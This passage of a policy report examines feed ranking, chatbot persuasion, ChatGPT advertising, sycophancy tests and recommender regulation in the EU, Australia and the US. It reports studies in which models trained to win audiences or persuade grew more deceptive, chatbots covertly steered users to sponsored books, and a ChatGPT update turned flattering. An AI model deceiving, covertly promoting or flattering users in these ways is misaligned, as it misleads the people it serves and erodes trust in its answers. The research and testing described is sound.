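| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, though nobody asked for deception and the audience never rewarded falsehood as such. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. In another, the model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

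The pattern is less consistent than the figures in the paper's abstract suggest. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Its most striking figure, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, is the increase from 1.66% to 4.79% in the last row of the table, while Llama's disinformation fell in the same contest.

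Simulated audiences are also a weak substitute for real ones. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, the models still won more contests, and misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average. The researchers checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. That confirms the gain in sales appeal but not the results for voters or followers. Unlike the simulated voters, real voters can look up a claim and punish a candidate who lied.

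El and Zou also count populism as a harm. Their example is a statement accusing the "radical progressive left" of an assault on the Constitution. They acknowledge that populism can express genuine public feeling, and an agonist would object to treating it as an error. The disinformation results don't depend on whether populism is a harm.

When El and Zou tried to train a model through OpenAI's service, a safeguard rejected the election material. The service had no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

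### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. A language model with web search checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

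The researchers tried several ways of making the models more persuasive. In one, they trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. In another, they trained models to imitate earlier conversations that had been persuasive. They also compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training. The table gives changes in percentage points.

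| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Both changes that increased persuasion reduced accuracy, while the change that improved accuracy had no detectable effect on persuasion. The first row is most relevant to company metrics because OpenAI had made those changes for ordinary users. The newer version dates from 27 March, so it is probably the one the company restored after withdrawing HH.

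The number of claims seems to link persuasiveness with inaccuracy. Models persuaded best when they filled a conversation with facts and evidence, but the more claims they made, the more of them were wrong. When instructed to argue from information, the March version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since one model that researchers told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer could therefore aim for well-sourced arguments without giving up persuasiveness, but rewarding a model for changing minds doesn't encourage this.

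Combining the most effective methods would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The chatbot would also make more inaccurate claims per conversation, six or seven out of 22 (about 30%) instead of about one out of 5.6 (16%). Between 36 and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the person, a common worry, added less than half a point.

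These effects are far larger than those in the feed experiments, but the comparison is misleading. In these studies, a model argued for one position on one issue, and the researchers asked about that issue straight away. Participants were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily sit through long political arguments with a chatbot. Ordinary chatbots are also not instructed to change anyone's vote, though a campaign could build one that is. With the researchers' method, a small model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They also expected that AI could surpass elite human persuaders, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) now reports that result.

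### Advertising and subscriptions

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The later figure may reflect a temporary holiday peak.

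OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the company's principles for ads in advance. Ads must not influence answers, must be labelled, and must not appear in conversations about politics or health. OpenAI also says that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Ads appear on the free service and the cheapest subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

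*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that keeping ads out of a chatbot's answers matters a great deal. In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted, with a zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

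| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

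The position of the sponsored books made little difference, but the chatbot's wording had a large effect, which labels didn't significantly reduce. People who had talked to a chatbot that promoted sponsored books were about as willing as the others to give up their book for a dollar, so the experiment doesn't show that they chose badly. Steering voters towards a candidate in this way would be more serious.

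ChatGPT's ads resemble the less effective kind of promotion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply while another reads the conversation and looks for matching ads. Outsiders can't easily confirm that the two are separate. OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but this is weak evidence of separation, because trust could stay high even if ads influenced the answers. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbots steered people without warning, fewer than a quarter noticed any bias.

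The separation also doesn't remove the incentive to increase use. Advertisers pay by the view or click, according to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, so more conversations mean more chances to sell ads. A promise not to maximise time spent doesn't rule out maximising daily users. Political conversations carry no ads, so there is no direct reward for prolonging them, but a user who comes for politics may stay to ask about holidays, where ads can appear.

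Subscriptions create a different incentive. If two people each pay $20 a month, but one uses $2 worth of computing power and the other uses $15, the company earns more from the first. It therefore has reason to answer questions quickly and well. But it still needs both to renew, and someone who feels attached to a flattering chatbot may be the most loyal customer. OpenAI released HH almost ten months before its first ad, so the incentive to encourage return visits doesn't depend on advertising.

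### Testing for bias and flattery

Testers commonly check a chatbot for political even-handedness by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in the side they favour. In Dana's town, a tester could ask for the best case for replacing the trailer park with apartments, then for the best case against. Judges compare the two answers for detail, evidence, caveats and refusals, and an even-handed chatbot does equally well on both.

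Flattery requires a different test, which repeats the same question but changes the user's stated opinion. Suppose a tester asks three invented chatbots 200 times whether the apartments would lower rents, posing as a supporter of the plan half the time and an opponent the other half.

| Chatbot | "Yes" to supporters | "Yes" to opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One-sided | 80% | 80% | 80% |
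| Flattering | 90% | 10% | 50% |

A test that measured only the average would pass the flattering chatbot, even though that chatbot would push the town's two camps further apart. The one-sided chatbot would pass if the test measured only the gap between supporters and opponents. Neither test measures accuracy, because a chatbot can mislead both sides equally. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues that used a politically balanced set of issues, the more persuasive models still made more false claims.

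Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test by 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its launch process. Outside evaluations of GPT-5 in 2025 focused on mental health. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing problems, but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. Similarly, a chatbot might pass every single-question test for political flattery and still drift towards a user's views over weeks, particularly if it remembers earlier chats. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect.

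### One private answer instead of a public feed

A feed that ranks posts by opponents of the apartments third still shows them to anyone who scrolls down. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and the reader can't tell what it left out. But the chatbot's developer controls the whole text and can require an answer about the apartments to include both sides' best arguments, whereas a platform has to wait for someone to post them.

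A chatbot's output also changes faster than the content on a social media platform. Polish parties took months or years to adapt to Facebook's formula, and many ordinary users never did. With a chatbot, one training run changes the writing for everyone who uses that model. Mistakes therefore spread quickly, but OpenAI could also restore an earlier version in about a day, while no platform could reverse the habits of its politicians and publishers that fast.

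Outsiders are much less likely to notice a mistake by a chatbot than one in a social media post. If a post on X gives the wrong date for a town's vote, residents can reply to it, volunteers can attach a note and researchers can count how many people saw it. If a chatbot gives a resident the wrong date, only she and the company have a record of the conversation. Her neighbour may get the right date from the same chatbot a minute later, and unless they compare answers, neither has reason to suspect an error.

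Researchers can use test accounts, as they have done on X, but a chatbot's answers may depend on a real user's stored memory and past chats. Volunteers could also donate their conversations, though they may be more reluctant to share these than a feed of other people's posts. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing a chatbot for hidden promotion is difficult without its instructions and logs, which the company holds. The flattery of April 2025 came to light quickly because it was so blatant that users posted examples and mocked them. Users would have much less to post about if a chatbot leaned only slightly towards what each of them already believed.

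## What do laws require of ranking systems, and do the rules fit the evidence?

Companies hold most of the evidence about how their systems affect the public, and many have no legal duty to examine it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, requires the largest platforms to do so. Other laws give users a choice of feed or restrict feeds for minors. None of these laws specifies how much weight a ranking system should give a reply. Some experts also want companies to run long tests and publish the results.

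### The European duty to look for risks

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 makes these companies assess four groups of "systemic risks":

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including free expression
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
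- harm to public health, minors and people's well-being, and gender-based violence

The assessment has to consider how the recommender system contributes to each risk. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, and names changes to the recommender as one option. The process runs as follows:

1. The company assesses its risks at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.
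2. It chooses its own measures and puts them in place.
3. An independent auditor, whom the company pays, checks its compliance every year. The company later publishes the assessment and the audit.
4. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, suspects a breach, it can open proceedings and issue preliminary findings. The company may then read the Commission's file and reply.
5. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

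Because companies write the assessments themselves, a report may identify a risk without leading to much change. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk from scam advertisements was known and stayed largely the same during the period covered by Meta's first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) states that TikTok's reports had also named some of the problems the Commission later raised about its feed.

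Elections are harder to assess than scams. A company could run a careful experiment and truthfully report no effect on users' attitudes, while its formula was leading political parties to post more attacks. But "civic discourse" is broad enough to include what parties post. Facebook's researchers learned about the Polish parties in 2019 by talking to them, and a good risk assessment would include such interviews as well as experiments.

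The election guidelines that the Commission published in 2024 advise platforms to make disinformation less prominent during campaigns, using clear and transparent methods, and to give users meaningful control over their feeds. A company may use other measures, but it must show that they work equally well.

### What the Commission has enforced

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against the formula behind TikTok's main feed. It objects to "rabbit holes", in which people who interact with videos about sadness or body image get more and more of them (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). According to the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". The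 party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip example makes the same mistake.

Officials told reporters that the finding against TikTok was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok disputes the finding, which isn't final. Most better-known cases concern other duties or treat ranking as one feature among several.

| Company and date | Subject | Part played by ranking |
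|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | Paid blue check marks, the advertising archive, researchers' access to data | None |
| TikTok, February 2026 | Addictive design | One of several features |
| Facebook and Instagram, July 2026 | Addictive design | One of several features |
| TikTok, November 2026 | "Rabbit holes" | Main subject |
| Facebook and Instagram, December 2026 | Scam advertisements | Not the subject |

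The X case ended in a €120 million fine, the first under the DSA. AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026) lists two preliminary findings, the one from February and another from July about protecting minors. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that the July finding against Meta covered endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications as well as personalised recommendations.

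The three cases that involve ranking are about compulsive use and mental health, but the Commission has also opened proceedings on democratic risks. In April 2024 it questioned Meta's demotion of political posts, asking among other things whether the company had properly assessed the effect on civic discourse and elections. In December 2024 it began to investigate whether TikTok had done enough to stop people from manipulating its recommender around Romania's presidential election.

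The December 2026 finding on scam advertisements comes from those proceedings against Meta, which had opened more than two and a half years earlier. Meta had begun to reverse its policy on political posts in January 2025. A company can change a ranking weight much faster than a regulator can investigate it, so a case about one formula may end after the company has replaced it. Enforcement may work better when it concerns a company's practices, such as whether it tests for a risk, because those change more slowly.

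### The right to another feed

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main factors in their recommendations and why some count more than others. They don't have to publish the weights. A platform could truthfully say that its feed gives priority to posts "you are likely to reply to" whether the reply weight is 5 or 1. In the earlier example of three posts, lowering the weight from 5 to 1 moved the insult from first place to last.

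Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The alternative doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok announced in 2023 that Europeans who turned personalisation off would see videos popular in their area and around the world. A feed without profiling can still rank by engagement, by using everyone's likes and comments instead of one person's. The engagement feed that Jia and colleagues tested worked this way, and people who read it disliked the other party more than people who read a chronological feed did.

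Platforms can also make the alternative to a profiled feed inconvenient. *Австралія запровадила нові правила вибору користувачів для алгоритмів соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that European regulators have complained that opting out is hard. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep the feed they had chosen, after a digital rights group objected that Facebook and Instagram kept switching people back to the profiled one.

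Australia's new law, which the government announced in September 2026, addresses that last problem. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed, either personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from social media accounts.

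GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the plan determines which accounts supply the posts, but not the order in which they appear. News reports, such as Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), have often described the plan as a switch to chronological feeds. But a platform could still put the most provocative posts from followed accounts first. The insult in the earlier example could stay at the top if it came from an account the user followed.

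*Australia passes online safety law* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the wider law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, by 97 votes to 43 on 25 November. The duty takes effect after a 12-month transition. The feed choice also depends on rules that the communications minister has yet to make, and the government is still consulting on which services the rules should cover and how the controls should work. Breaches of the duty can cost a company up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election.

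Few people use feed settings they have to find, so asking everyone directly should lead far more people to change feeds. It is less clear whether this would help democracy. In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds had no detectable effect on political attitudes and contained more posts from untrustworthy sources. The 2023 experiment on X suggests the choice may matter most for new users, who don't yet follow accounts they found through a ranked feed.

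Platforms object that engagement falls whenever they turn ranking off. Hutchinson replies that less scrolling may be good for society even if it is bad for the companies. That is a reasonable answer for people who regret the time they spend, but time on an app is a poor measure of whether someone is well informed. An expert comment in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* objects instead that people who opt out of the feed "cannot opt out of being profiled", and recommends making the safer setting the default and limiting what recommenders may optimize for.

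### Feeds for minors

Rules for minors come closest to regulating the ranking objective. In its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA, the Commission advises platforms to rely more on what young users explicitly say they want than on their behaviour. Ranking systems would then give less weight to viewing time and more to signals such as "not interested". Khambatta and colleagues' experiment with "ideal" articles supports this approach, although they tested adults. Explicit feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour, as it did in ChatGPT's flattering update.

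American states have mostly restricted the use of personal data instead. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that legislators in 35 states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, and that more than a dozen became law. In 2024, California and New York passed laws that forbid "addictive feeds" for minors without a parent's consent. With some exceptions, these are feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or the user's device.

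A platform that shows every 15-year-old the posts with the most comments falls outside that definition, even if most of the comments are insults, because it uses no information about the individual. A platform that predicts from each teenager's survey answers which posts she will find worthwhile would probably need a parent's consent. The laws may still reduce compulsive use, their main purpose, but they don't distinguish a good ranking objective from a bad one.

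In Ireland, People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) goes further, proposing that video platforms be barred from using recommender algorithms for under-18s or users of unknown age. Adults would get recommendations based on profiling only if they opted in. Since few people change a default, that would turn off most profiled recommendations on those services.

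### Long tests and published metrics

Moehring and colleagues, a group of 16 researchers and former industry staff whom the Knight-Georgetown Institute brought together, think that a choice between today's feeds and chronological ones is a false one. Chronological feeds reward spam-like posting, they argue, and a ban on personalisation would also rule out designs that could serve users better. They would instead require platforms to:

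- publish the data sources and weights in their recommenders
- publish the metrics they use to judge long-term value to users and to evaluate the teams that design recommenders
- offer at least one feed designed for long-term value, and make it the default for minors
- keep holdout groups for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them

Team metrics would show outsiders what a feed team is likely to work on, which X's published code does not. If a company disclosed that it judged its feed team by daily users alone, outsiders would know to expect little work on anything else.

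A 12-month test would have shown YouTube's recovery after the company demoted tabloid-style videos, but it might not have shown the slower loss at Facebook from weaker quality terms.

Platforms could add political questions to these tests, and they have enough users to get precise estimates. Suppose a platform with 45 million users holds out 1% of them, or 450,000 people. Stray and colleagues measured a pooled fall in polarization of 0.027 standard deviations. To detect an effect of that size reliably, the platform would need about 21,600 survey answers from the holdout group and the same number from a comparison group. About one in 21 people held out would have to answer, which is plausible if the survey is short.

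But the group's proposals focus on long-term value to users and leave out harm to anyone else. A 12-month holdout test would count the joke about the poll workers as a benefit and, like shorter tests, would not detect changes in what people post.

For countries outside the United States, Moehring and colleagues would also require platforms to continuously publish a representative sample of the public posts that people see in a typical session, along with samples of the posts that spread furthest. In the earlier example of a hundred posters, comparing these samples from year to year would show the rise in angry posts that a comparison of two feeds misses. It couldn't show that ranking caused the rise, since a bitter election could have the same effect.

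Article 40 of the DSA already lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. The Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, give the results of companies' tests of new features as an example of such data. But researchers can't order a platform to run a new experiment, so if a company has never asked its holdout group about elections, they can't get that data.

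Companies may object that publishing their weights would help spammers and reveal trade secrets. X has published its weights, which shows that disclosure is possible but not that it is harmless. Publishing test results carries less risk of gaming, because a finding that a year of ranking changes lowered trust in courts by two points, for example, would be of little use to a spammer.

### What American law allows

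In the United States, the First Amendment limits what any legislature can require of a feed. The main case is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida had restricted platforms from demoting posts by or about political candidates, and Texas had barred large platforms from demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent the challenges to both laws back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered.

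In guidance to the lower courts, the majority also wrote that when a platform selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, the result is the platform's own expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles. A state may not interfere with that expression "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law requiring platforms to use Jia and colleagues' harm score, or to show equal numbers of posts from the left and the right, would therefore be very hard to defend.

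The Court explicitly left open the case of a feed that responds only to users' behavior and applies no standards of the company's own. A company that adds terms for accuracy or civility to its formula may therefore have stronger protection than one that ranks purely by predicted clicks. All large platforms have content rules, so none ranks purely by predicted clicks, but the distinction could matter for laws aimed at the engagement part of a formula. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law on minors' feeds stand for the time being, but blocked a separate rule about like counts. The court said that whether such a feed is expression depends on the facts about that feed.

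Courts have limited disclosure laws too. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked parts of another California law that would have required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to publish a reply weight seems legally safer, because the weight is a fact about a product and publishing it doesn't require the company to take a position on a political controversy. Moehring and colleagues wrote their main proposals with American law in mind, which helps explain why they ask for tests, choices and published numbers instead of a required formula.

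### The danger of political control

Critics of these laws fear that governments will use them to decide which political opinions spread. The American ambassador to Australia, David Brat, said that vague definitions of harm and large fines "will push platforms to censor lawful speech". Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the Australian law "a blank check for political censorship". Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's more cautious analysis of the draft, also said that it might have a chilling effect on expression.

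Brat is right about the incentive: if a company can be fined for leaving a harmful post in people's feeds but loses little by demoting a harmless one, it will tend to demote any post it has doubts about. Facebook did something similar under political pressure in late 2021, when it demoted all "sensitive" topics.

In August 2024, a European commissioner put clear political pressure on X. Hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on the platform, Thierry Breton, who oversaw the DSA, published a letter reminding Musk of his duties under the law and warning about the spread of harmful content. The Commission later said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. Breton had no power to stop the interview, which went ahead, but the Commission had the power to fine X.

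Defenders of the DSA can reply that it also guards against excessive demotion. Free expression is among the rights that companies must assess, and the Commission has questioned Meta about showing people too little political content. Companies can also challenge fines in the EU's courts. These protections are useful but slow, and a company that wants to avoid an investigation may give in long before a court hears the case.

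Australia has kept further away from politics. A University of Technology Sydney analysis of the September draft (UTS, 2026) found little to suggest that the duty would extend in practice to democracy, electoral integrity or media freedom. That leaves a minister less room to interfere with political posts, but a company could probably comply fully while its formula rewarded attacks on opponents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese similarly defends the feed choice as "giving people control" rather than giving it to the government.

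The risk of political control therefore depends on the kind of rule. A government would find it hard to favour its own side by requiring every platform to run a 12-month test or remember which feed a user chose. It could do so much more easily by deciding whether a platform had done enough about "civic discourse" in the month before an election. A regulator independent of the government would be safer than a minister or commissioner for making that decision. It could judge whether a company had measured a risk and responded to the results without saying which posts should rank higher.

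The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, suggests supporting open networks that separate the social network from the ranking of its posts, as Bluesky does. Neither a company nor a ministry would then control a single ranking formula for everyone. But users who enjoy attacks on their opponents could still choose a feed that shows such attacks.
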